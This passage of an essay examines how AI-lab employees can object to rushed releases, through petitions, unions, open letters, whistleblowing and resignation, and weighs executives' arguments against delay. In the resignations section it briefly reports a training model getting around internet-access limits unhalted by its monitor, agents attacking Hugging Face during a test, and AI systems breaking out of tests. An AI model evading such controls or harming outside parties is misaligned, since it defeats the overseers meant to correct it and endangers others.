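Suppose the organiser sets the number at 50 for Granovetter's second crowd. Anyone who signs knows that her name will appear with at least 49 others or not at all, so everyone with a threshold of 49 or less can agree. One person has a threshold of 0, two have a threshold of 2, and 47 have thresholds from 3 to 49, which makes exactly 50. The organiser publishes the letter with their names. The person with threshold 50 can now join, then the person with threshold 51, and eventually all 100 sign, whereas only one person in the same crowd took part when people had to act in the open.

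In that crowd even a target of three would have worked. But a real organiser does not know anyone's threshold. If she sets the target too high, the letter never appears. Too low a target will put off the more cautious people, and the letter may come out with few names and make the group look weak. She could instead ask each person how many other names they would need to see, then publish the largest list on which everyone's condition is met.

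The method depends on trust in whoever holds the list. A hostile manager would want to see which employees would oppose the launch if enough others did, so the list should not be on a company laptop or in a company chat. People may also change their minds between signing and publication, especially if the company announces a change, so the organiser should ask them to confirm before publishing. The organiser should also set a date for deleting the list if too few people sign. For a launch in ten days, that date might be the end of the week.

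### From a staff-meeting question to a walkout

The easiest thing a group can do is ask questions. If five people at a staff meeting ask which safety test is unfinished, an executive will find it harder to move on than if one person asks. The five need to agree on the question beforehand and be willing to be seen asking it. They will most likely get a prepared answer, as the DeepMind employee described.

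In February 2026 more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, according to The Decoder. They wanted Google to refuse to let Gemini, its AI model, be used for surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic, which had refused the same uses, so the employees had picked an executive who was likely to listen. An internal petition like this keeps the dispute inside the company, which makes it easier for managers to give way but also to do nothing. Managers will also see the signatories' names unless the organisers withhold them.

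An open letter lets employees reach colleagues at other companies as well as the public. Google and OpenAI staff published one called "We Will Not Be Divided" during the same dispute. It had over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, when Engadget reported on it in *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. The signers believed that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). This resembles Granovetter's problem, with the two companies' staff in place of his crowd.

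The organisers of that letter checked that every signer was a current employee and let people withhold their names from the public, which about half did. Checking matters because a company can discredit a whole letter by finding one invented name on it. Anonymous signers add to the total at less risk to themselves, but they have to trust the organisers with their identities, and readers have to trust the organisers' checks. A manager cannot tell whether the anonymous half includes anyone she would struggle to replace. Amazon employees sent their chief executive an open letter about AI in November 2025, and this difficulty applied to all of its more than 1,000 signers because none were named, according to *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025).

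Workers can also jointly refuse a task. DeepMind staff have considered "research strikes", in which they would keep working but avoid anything likely to significantly improve core products such as Gemini, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Refusing a task takes fewer people than a petition if the release depends on their work. If a release needs six engineers who know how to prepare a model for customers, a refusal by four of them may be enough to delay it. Those who refuse run a greater risk than petitioners, because managers can easily tell who has stopped work and may discipline them. Whether the law protects them depends on the country and the reason for the refusal.

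Liguori told Steinhorn that companies could not withstand strikes because AI systems need continuous maintenance, though she did not think a strike was close. That dependence is also a reason for people worried about safety to be careful, because a strike by the staff who answer alerts or fix security flaws could endanger users. A research strike avoids this risk because the people who keep the existing system safe continue working.

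A conditional pledge to resign works like the held-back signature but involves a much larger sacrifice. Each person promises to leave if the company goes ahead and enough colleagues have made the same promise. Thresholds will be high because people have families, visas and unvested shares to consider. The threat also has to be believable. In November 2023 more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought back Sam Altman as chief executive. They could make that threat because Microsoft had offered to hire them. A group without another employer waiting would need savings or outside funding. If the company goes ahead despite the pledge and only a few people resign, it loses its most committed critics and learns that the rest will stay.

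Employees who own shares in a listed company may be able to put a proposal to its annual meeting, as Amazon staff did over climate policy in 2019. They could ask the board to report how often the company has shortened safety tests to meet a release date. They need to have held enough shares for long enough, and they have to file months ahead. The results are usually advisory in the United States, and the founders control most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta. Such a proposal is better suited to changing release policy than to stopping one launch.

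### Union recognition at Google DeepMind

Recognition gives a union the right to negotiate for a group of workers. Seeking recognition takes longer than running a petition, but if the union wins it, staff do not have to organise from scratch for every dispute.

The DeepMind campaign shows the steps towards union recognition under British law. In early May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite asked the company to recognise them voluntarily or agree to mediated talks, and gave it ten working days to respond. In a vote of CWU members at DeepMind, 98% had backed the request. Because only existing members took part, the result is weak evidence of support across the whole office. The company replied that there had been "no vote to unionise", according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*.

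Several meetings followed without agreement. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that handles such disputes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises WIRED's reporting. If the committee finds enough support, it can trigger a ballot whose result binds the company. A CWU officer said management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. By 1 December, nearly seven months after the first letter, employees were still waiting to vote.

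Google agreed in November to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices after a change in the law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, according to Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*. Organisers start from a low base in the United States, where 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with 10% in other jobs, according to official figures cited by Steinhorn.

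Winning the ballot may not give DeepMind's staff a say over what the company builds. Their demands include an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. According to Steinhorn, management's legal position is that a union could negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over contracts and technologies. If that is correct, staff would have to persuade or press the company to agree to anything further.

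### A contract that requires notice

Some employers have agreed to negotiate about technology. The union at Politico, a political news company, won a clause on AI in its first contract, which members ratified in 2024. Politico must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that materially affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI it uses in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025).

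A clause like this requires management to tell the union before launching a tool, then wait and negotiate. The union can use those 60 days to ask for tests or changes, whereas without the clause staff would have to find a way to object after the launch. Bargaining in good faith does not oblige the two sides to agree, so the clause gives staff time and a hearing but no general veto.

Politico launched two AI products without following the clause. Live Summaries posted accounts of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate at the top of its homepage. Capitol AI Report-Builder wrote reports of about 500 words for paying subscribers. Nobody in the newsroom reviewed the output of either, and both produced factual errors. The union filed grievances in August 2024 and later took the case to arbitration, where an outside decision-maker would rule on whether Politico had broken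 the contract.

Politico argued that its product teams were outside the newsroom and that its engineers checked quality, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. The arbitrator rejected the first argument because summarising live events is newsgathering, whichever department runs the software. He ruled on 26 November 2025 that Politico had broken the contract's terms on notice, bargaining and human oversight. After months of further negotiation, Politico agreed to shut down the Report-Builder and not to revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *VICTORY*. The fullest accounts of the case come from the union side, which won.

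Staff at an AI developer could copy only parts of the newsroom's contract. The notice clause covers tools that change the journalists' own work. A similar clause at a frontier developer might cover the internal deployment of a coding agent, since that changes how engineers work. It would fit a public release less well, because a dangerous product can leave its builders' duties unchanged. The rule on ethical standards is more promising. If a union contract required releases to follow the company's safety framework, an outside arbitrator could decide whether a launch had broken it. The company would have little reason to agree to this unless its staff had a lot of leverage.

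Arbitration is also slow. The ruling came 15 months after the first grievances, and by then Politico had used Live Summaries again, at the October 2024 debate. Staff at an AI company would want a clause that puts a disputed release on hold until the arbitrator rules, and requires a ruling within days.

### Choosing the words

An organiser has to write a demand before she knows how many colleagues will sign it, and the wording affects how willing they are. More will sign a request to publish a test report than one to cancel a launch, because they risk less and have less to disagree with. The company also gives up less by agreeing to publish.

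Pacing the Frontier, a statement that staff at several frontier developers signed in July 2026, illustrates the trade-off. The signers asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to control how fast AI systems take over AI research, according to Fortune. By the autumn 1,386 people had signed, which one of them, the OpenAI researcher Jasmine Wang, guessed was 8–10% of all frontier lab employees, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI could endorse the idea without changing any release date. It said that the world would need to slow AI progress "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to the tools, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

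An ambitious demand can attract signers too, if people do not take it literally. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and gathered over 50,000 signatures in under two months. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signers and heard from 37. Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". The respondents had signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and one thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious. The sample is small and self-selected, and most of these people had less to lose than an employee who signs against her own employer. A manager who receives such a letter can also ask the signers what they actually want and get many different answers.

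A modest demand can commit a company to something if it specifies an action and a deadline. Nearly everyone would sign a request to "take more care" with the payments assistant in the earlier memo, but the company could agree to it and change nothing. A request to repeat the timeout test and show the launch team the result before 9 March is almost as easy to sign, and on that date everyone will know whether the company did it.

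### Scarce skills and a shared demand

The argument for organising depends on the workers being hard to replace. That is plausible for people who train frontier models, but less so for engineers who connect a supplier's chatbot to a bank's app or contractors who label data. A petition from these workers is therefore a weaker threat. Even at a frontier developer, 500 signatures from people with no part in a release may worry managers less than five from the team that has to finish it. Researchers may also become easier to replace. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they wanted to organise now, before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable too.

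It also depends on the workers wanting the same thing. In Granovetter's model, everyone is deciding whether to join the same action, and people differ only in how many others must join first. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that AI workers in the United States seem to worry more about the technology's threat to human survival than about military contracts, so a demand that unites the London office might divide a Californian one. Workers worried about a launch can also disagree about what to ask for. If 100 of them split between a later date, a narrower release and a halt to training, their manager faces three smaller groups and can settle with whichever asks for least.

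## The case for going outside the company or resigning

Hotlines and petitions both leave the decision with the company. Some current and former employees think that is the problem, because a company that loses customers and investors by waiting is a poor judge of whether it is rushing. Its managers may listen to every objection and still release too early each time.

Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) made the case for going outside the company in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on behalf of 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that special corporate governance structures are not enough to change that. The companies also know far more than anyone else about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. At the time, they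 had only weak duties to share this information with governments, and none to share it with the public. Until governments could oversee the companies properly, employees were among the few people who could hold them to account. California and the European Union have since placed duties on frontier developers, so part of the argument is out of date, but the financial incentives remain.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said the company understands the dangers but believes that nobody else will act responsibly and that it must therefore get there first, according to Khaleej Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026). If he is right, a worker gains little by warning Anthropic's managers that AI is dangerous, because they already agree and take it as a reason to hurry. Coxon thought that people should not use a company's internal chat to decide on such a gamble,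 according to The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade*.

### Where a worker can take a warning

A worker gives up the least by talking to an independent lawyer, who has to keep the conversation confidential and can explain which disclosures the law protects. A support charity such as AIWI may also help her think through her options, but it may not have a lawyer's legal duty of secrecy, so she should ask about that before describing a confidential test. These conversations take some money and time, and neither the lawyer nor the charity can delay a launch.

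A regulator can sometimes demand documents or stop a product. The writer of the payments memo could probably approach one, because financial regulators already deal with companies that charge customers twice. An engineer who fears that a model will help future attackers may have no regulator to approach. As Hilton and colleagues pointed out, ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. A worker who reports to a regulator also gives up control over timing. The agency may take months and may never tell her what it did.

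Legislators can ask questions in public, hold hearings and propose laws. After Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Coxon had suggested only that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. A politician will probably fit a worker's warning into his own programme, and passing a bill usually takes much longer than launching a product.

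A journalist can publish within days and may be able to keep the worker's name secret. But the worker loses control over what the public reads, and she will probably break her confidentiality agreement if she hands over documents. To avoid helping attackers, she can describe the decision, such as managers skipping a test, without explaining how to get past the safeguard.

A worker who resigns publicly gives up her salary, her access and any shares she has not yet earned so that she can speak in her own name. She usually still has a duty of confidentiality, which limits what she can say. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI also risked losing shares they had already earned.

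### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and left in April 2024, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. The agreement OpenAI gave departing employees to sign forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to admit that the agreement existed, according to a report by the news site Vox that Willison quotes. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, which might be worth millions of dollars.

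Vested equity is shares, or similar rights, that an employee has already earned by staying long enough. OpenAI was therefore threatening to take back past pay, a much harsher penalty than withholding a bonus. Kokotajlo refused to sign, even though the equity he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI, but he still had to keep its technical secrets.

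The secrecy helped keep the system going. People who had signed could not mention the agreement, so the next person to leave had no easy way to find out whether anyone had refused. Kokotajlo could talk about the agreement, and he gave details to Vox.

Vox first reported on OpenAI's threat to take back vested equity on 17 May 2024. Such threats were fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley, and staff had to decide quickly, according to AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024). A Californian employment lawyer told Vox the threat was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported. The next day, Sam Altman wrote, "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop." He apologised for the contracts and said he "did not know this was happening" and should have, according to Gizmodo.

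The following Wednesday, Vox published leaked documents, including one from April 2023 that Altman had signed. That document set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity and gave that company sweeping powers. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know about the threats. His signature shows that he had the chance to know, but it does not prove that he was lying, because executives sign long legal papers without reading every clause.

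OpenAI gave way on Thursday 23 May, telling former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). On those terms, Kokotajlo would keep his equity. The company also promised to remove the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers. It released former employees from bans they had already signed, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other, as Quartz reported. A spokesperson told CNBC that OpenAI was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now", according to NBC Los Angeles.

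OpenAI had used such agreements since at least 2019 and dropped them six days after the first report. This is good evidence that publicity can change a company's behaviour quickly. But OpenAI lost little by giving up a contract clause, and anyone could see what was wrong with it. A company would lose much more by delaying a model, and few readers could judge whether the delay was justified.

Jan Leike's resignation became public in the same week. He had led the "superalignment" team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who also left. The team was meant to find ways to control AI more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He called leaving "one of the hardest things I have ever done", because the work was so urgent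 (Fast Company Middle East, *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’*).

Leike complained about priorities more than speed. Fortune later reported that his team never received the 20% of OpenAI's computing power that the company had promised it. A later launch date would have helped only if OpenAI had used the extra time and computing power for his team's work.

### The four principles of the Right to Warn letter

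Hilton, Kokotajlo and the other signers published their letter on 4 June 2024, 12 days after OpenAI's retreat. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not take away vested pay in response to such criticism.
2. Current and former staff will have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
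3. The company will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with those bodies or the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. The company will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded most of the first demand. It has only partly met the second, because its Integrity Line lets staff report anonymously but sends their reports to the company's own compliance team. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI had announced its Safety and Security Committee a week before the letter. The committee is unlikely to have satisfied the letter's signatories, who had just written that internal governance was not enough.

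The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because the company would have to tolerate some leaks. The signers agreed that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should use it first. They did not define when a process has failed. If launch reviewers read a worker's evidence carefully and disagree with her, she may feel that the process has failed even though her manager thinks it worked.

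Seven people signed the letter by name and six anonymously. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees. The four who still worked there all withheld their names, and the only current employee to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. This fits the signers' claim that staff feared retaliation. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter. Its principles would make it safer to object to a rushed release, but they do not limit how fast a company may release AI systems.

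### The resignations of 2026

People who left AI companies had quite different complaints, but news coverage tends to treat all their departures as protests about speed. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, for example, grouped several of them under safety, ethics and "moving too fast".

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team until February. In a letter about his departure, he wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he gave no specific reason for leaving. According to Tech Brew (2026), he was concerned about crises beyond AI, felt constant pressure "to set aside what matters most" and planned to study poetry. Some of that pressure may have come from deadlines, but the letter has too little detail to be much use as evidence about the pace of releases.

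Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in the same week over advertising in ChatGPT. In the New York Times, she compared OpenAI's path to Facebook's and argued that users had trusted the chatbot with an "archive of human candor". OpenAI had said it would label advertisements and keep them from influencing answers, but Hitzig feared the company would weaken these promises as it came to depend on the money. Like the Right to Warn signers, she distrusted companies under financial pressure, but she objected to the advertising itself, so delaying the rollout would not have resolved her concern.

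Coxon resigned on 8 September over the pace of AI development. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *Gambling with our lives*. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler had made a similar complaint about the race between AI companies when he left OpenAI. Coxon objected to the whole race towards AI that can improve itself and did not ask anyone to postpone a particular product.

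Coxon supported agreements between American companies to slow down, and he urged researchers to call for different conditions instead of quietly carrying on with their work. One reader's complaint that he had offered "zero solutions" is therefore unfair. He did not explain how to enforce such an agreement, but that is a lot to expect from a series of social media posts.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said that AI development needed to slow down, according to Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026). Coxon may have influenced Amodei, but the order of events doesn't prove it, since Amodei may also have been responding to AI systems breaking out of their tests that summer.

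David Robinson's resignation in October had the most to do with releases. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

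Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and improving the safeguards. He argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. That may be tolerable when failures are small and repairable, but he thought AI was becoming too capable for this approach. Besides the Hugging Face attack, he cited a later case in which a model in training got around limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff, but it did not automatically shut the model down as it should have.

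According to Mint's *No place to grow artificial minds*, he wanted companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields, such as nuclear power, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He also wanted researchers to find new ways to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable systems. That would mean a delay with no end date, because nobody knows when those methods will be ready.

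OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. That same week, it had shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed internal safety tests. Robinson's criticism may still be right, since a company can stop one bad launch and still run too many launches too close together.

### Staying or leaving

Someone who gives up a well-paid job over a warning probably believes it, and the more they gave up, the stronger the evidence is for an outsider. Kokotajlo put most of his family's wealth at risk. Readers were more suspicious of Robinson. One wanted everyone who resigns from an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese report on the resignation. Another joked that such people speak freely once they have made enough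 money from AI.

Disclosing shareholdings would be useful, but it might support the person who resigned. A former employee who has sold all her shares can criticise the company without losing money, whereas one who still holds them loses money if the warning lowers their value. Some critics have also claimed that public resignations are part of a coordinated effort to encourage government intervention, but the people they accused have denied this. Robinson hired a public relations firm to handle the attention and said that the decision to speak was entirely his own, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*.

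People who leave can also speak more freely. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, Joshua Achiam, its former chief futurist, who had left in July, could publicly press for details of what they had allegedly mishandled. But some people speak out without leaving. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon while still working there. A senior researcher can probably do this more safely than a new recruit.

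The strongest reason to stay is access. Someone who resigns stops seeing test results and attending launch meetings, and her knowledge soon goes out of date. Robinson can describe how OpenAI prepared its last 12 major launches, but he will not see the draft safety report for the next one or be there to object to a misleading sentence in it.

To illustrate Hirschman's point about losing the best critics, suppose eight members of a 20-person safety team want to delay a launch. If five of them resign, the share of the team in favour of delay falls from 40% to 20%. Their replacements may be less worried, since people with strong doubts about the company are less likely to apply.

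Resignations at OpenAI may have made further resignations more likely, as Granovetter's model would predict. Fortune (2024) named eight researchers, including the co-founder John Schulman, who left after Leike and Sutskever. Some months earlier, Leike had said his whole team had about 20 people, though not all of the eight worked for him. Rosie Campbell, another safety researcher, later left with concerns about how the culture had changed since so many important people had gone, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*.

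The effect of resigning depends on the person's job. Coxon helped make models more capable, so by leaving he withdrew a little effort from the race he objected to. When Robinson left, OpenAI lost someone whose job was to tell the public about its risks. A worried pretraining researcher therefore has a better case for resigning than an equally worried safety tester, unless the tester has concluded her work only makes a bad process look respectable.

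A company founded to build AI more safely can still end up racing its competitors. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety and started their company in 2021. Five years later, Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it was racing too.

Robinson wrote that he could have stayed at OpenAI and fought to change its staffing and culture, but that everyone was so busy with current work that they had little time for anything larger. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* has "should have stayed", which would express regret, but Playtech's "could have" fits the rest of his argument better. Robinson concluded that AI safety also needs pressure from outside. Campbell, too, believed she could do more elsewhere.

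Altman has given employees with safety concerns some reason to doubt their influence. He told the New Yorker that his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. When staff raised concerns about OpenAI's work for the Pentagon, he told them that they did not get to weigh in on military operations. He has the final say on launches too, although he was not talking about them.

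These accounts are weak evidence that people have more influence after leaving. Robinson and Campbell were explaining a decision they had just made and could not yet know what they would achieve outside. People who stay and get a launch changed rarely write essays about it. Robinson's career partly supports staying, because OpenAI still uses the framework he helped draft.

### What outsiders can do with a warning

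People who take a concern outside the company assume an outsider can understand it. The concern about OpenAI's exit agreements was easy to understand because Vox could print the terms and readers could see what the company should do. Coxon reached a huge audience, but he named no test or release for a regulator to examine. 凤凰网's article on Robinson ended its account of such letters with a wish for real evidence that AI has to slow down.

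Former employees often cannot provide that evidence without breaching confidentiality, so the public has to decide whether to trust them. Matias (2026) called Robinson one of the wisest and most principled people he knows, and wrote that others should act when such a person decides a problem is too deep to solve from inside. Knowing Robinson's character gives his friends a good reason to take him seriously, but strangers need evidence they can check.

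As with the embedded evaluators, a worker may help a regulator most by saying which test result to ask for. Her lawyer can advise her on whether even this much is confidential.

The case for going outside also assumes that someone outside the company has the power and time to act. US officials did delay GPT-5.6. But a worker who has ten days before a launch may not find an official with the authority to stop it who can understand the test results in time. Repeated resignations and public warnings could also make officials and the public slower to respond. Robinson opened his essay by admitting that resigning from OpenAI had become "something of a cliché".

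## The case for keeping to the schedule, and whether one company's delay helps

A worker who asks for a delay may be wrong. The test result that alarmed her may have an innocent explanation, or the two extra weeks she wants may not make the product any safer. Executives who resist delay add that waiting also harms people who need the product. They disagree with the objectors about how much a company learns by waiting, who should decide, and what rivals will do in the meantime, but hardly any executive defends launching a product he knows to be dangerous.

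### Learning from use

Customers soon put a product into situations no tester thought of. The engineer who wrote the payments memo admitted she didn't know the true failure rate, and she would have learned it within days of a launch. Sam Altman takes a fairly relaxed view of setbacks. He said in November that there will be periods "where something goes wrong" but the overall trend is that "huge value is being created", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026).

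In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to show how a dangerous one would behave (Amodei, 2026). He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, a company that stops too early cannot use the time for useful research.

But Amodei thinks today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", which supports delay, because a company can learn a great deal from the models it already has before it releases the next one. Learning from use also works best when the company can spot a fault quickly and repair it, as with a chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours, and works badly when the first sign of a fault is a successful attack on a hospital. A staged release gives the company much of the same information from far fewer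 users. The value of learning from use also can't justify hurrying a training run, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test.

### Benefits that arrive late

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. For patients like him, a cure delayed by a few years has no benefit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that sound policy must weigh a technology's potential benefits alongside its risks. He is partly replying to the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration against building superintelligence.

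As a rough example, suppose the payments assistant would save its customers $50,000 worth of time a week, so a two-week delay would cost them $100,000. Without the extra work, there is a 6% chance of a fault that costs $5 million. If the two weeks cut that chance to 1%, they avoid an expected loss of $250,000, and the company should wait. If they cut it only to 5%, they avoid $50,000, and the company should launch. The initial danger is the same in both cases, so a worker pressing for delay needs to show both that the product is dangerous and that the delay would reduce the danger enough to justify waiting.

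The calculation is much harder for a frontier model, because estimates of the chance of a catastrophe differ by factors of a hundred or more. Waiting may do less harm than it seems to, though, since customers can often use a rival's product or an older model. Even if AI stopped improving, companies could still get more out of it. Amodei told a conference in September that they are using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the technology's possible value, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That figure is an executive's guess, and getting more out of existing models would not help a patient who needs a discovery that none of them can make.

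### Whether customers and courts keep companies careful

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks labs already have a commercial reason to be cautious. He wrote in September 2026 that people won't want AI agents that ignore their wishes, so "labs have a strong natural incentive to make their models more aligned". Meta had delayed its own Muse agent over safety and security concerns without asking anyone else to do the same. He described the delay as simply part of Meta's "day-to-day work".

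Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that many AI companies use to train their models. He told the same September conference that companies should pause if they notice a product isn't safe, but otherwise "run as fast as they can". He called speed versus safety "a false choice". He also thinks existing laws are enough to hold companies responsible, according to *Mark Zuckerberg e Jensen Huang se juntam contra a pausa no desenvolvimento* (Caparroz, 2026).

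Zuckerberg's argument works for harms that fall on the customer. A business will stop using an assistant that pays the same bill twice. The argument is much weaker when someone else is harmed. Hugging Face was not the customer in OpenAI's test, and a criminal who uses a model to break into a bank may want to keep using it. During training and internal deployment, there may be no paying customer at all. The law can fill part of this gap, but courts usually act after the harm, and the damage could be more than the company can pay.

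Huang has a financial interest in the answer, since a slowdown could reduce demand for chips. His rule is still useful to a worker, because he accepts that a company should pause when it notices a danger. In most disputes about a launch, an engineer thinks she has noticed a danger and her manager doubts it.

Altman makes an argument similar to Huang's "false choice" when he says that more spending on safety "will allow us to continue to progress model capability a lot", according to NDTV's *Fired For Prioritising Safety*. That may be true where a shortage of staff or computing power is holding up the safety work, but more money can't always shorten a test. The payments engineer needed five working days to repeat hers, and a second engineer might have saved one day.

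### Partial evidence and responsibility

An employee usually sees only one part of a launch. Managers see more and are responsible for the result, while an employee who objects faces few consequences if the delay turns out to be pointless.

In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. He was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and rivals were rushing out their own models, but he told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which drew on Bloomberg reporting.

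Both sides can cite this story. The worst fears were mistaken, as managers often suspect, but nobody could have known that without the tests, which caused a week's delay. Amodei called the delay "painful". A false alarm that caused a six-month delay would be harder to justify, so it makes sense to demand stronger evidence from workers who want longer delays.

The argument from responsibility also has a weak point. A manager who launches on time may get praise and a bonus now, while any harm comes later and to other people. She can also properly answer for a decision only if she knew the risks when she made it. A written objection leaves the decision with her and makes it harder to claim afterwards that nobody told her about the risks.

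### The rival who doesn't wait

Executives at frontier developers give the most weight to competition. They argue that if a careful company waits, a less careful one may take its customers and researchers and end up with the most capable model in the world, in which case the delay would have made everyone less safe.

Many safety-minded staff accept part of this argument. The employees who signed the Pacing the Frontier letter wrote that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one developer from slowing alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Axios adds that American developers and policymakers fear losing the lead to China, and that roughly 40% of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI. Huang told Congress in December that "America must win the global AI competition", the Los Angeles Times reported.

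Anthropic's early history supports the argument. The company had the first version of Claude ready shortly before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and held it back for about six months. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said the delay had "real commercial consequences". ChatGPT made OpenAI famous and set off the race that Anthropic had hoped to avoid starting. The delay may have given Anthropic time to improve its model, but it didn't slow the industry for long.

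The argument fits some companies much better than others. A bank that launches a chatbot two weeks late has no effect on who leads in AI. At a frontier developer, a worker can ask her manager which rival would get ahead, by how much, and what that rival would do with the advantage. "Someone else will do it" is often true, but a manager can say it about a delay of any length, so it cannot by itself show that a particular delay is too long.

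### A game with two companies

Suppose companies A and B are about to launch similar models. Each can launch now or spend six weeks on more tests. The market is worth 20 points. If they launch at the same time, they get 10 each. If one launches first, it gets 15 and the other gets 5. Every rushed launch also lowers each company's score by 3 points, because an accident at one of them brings distrust and stricter rules for the whole industry.

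The table gives A's result first and then B's.

| | B delays | B launches now |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
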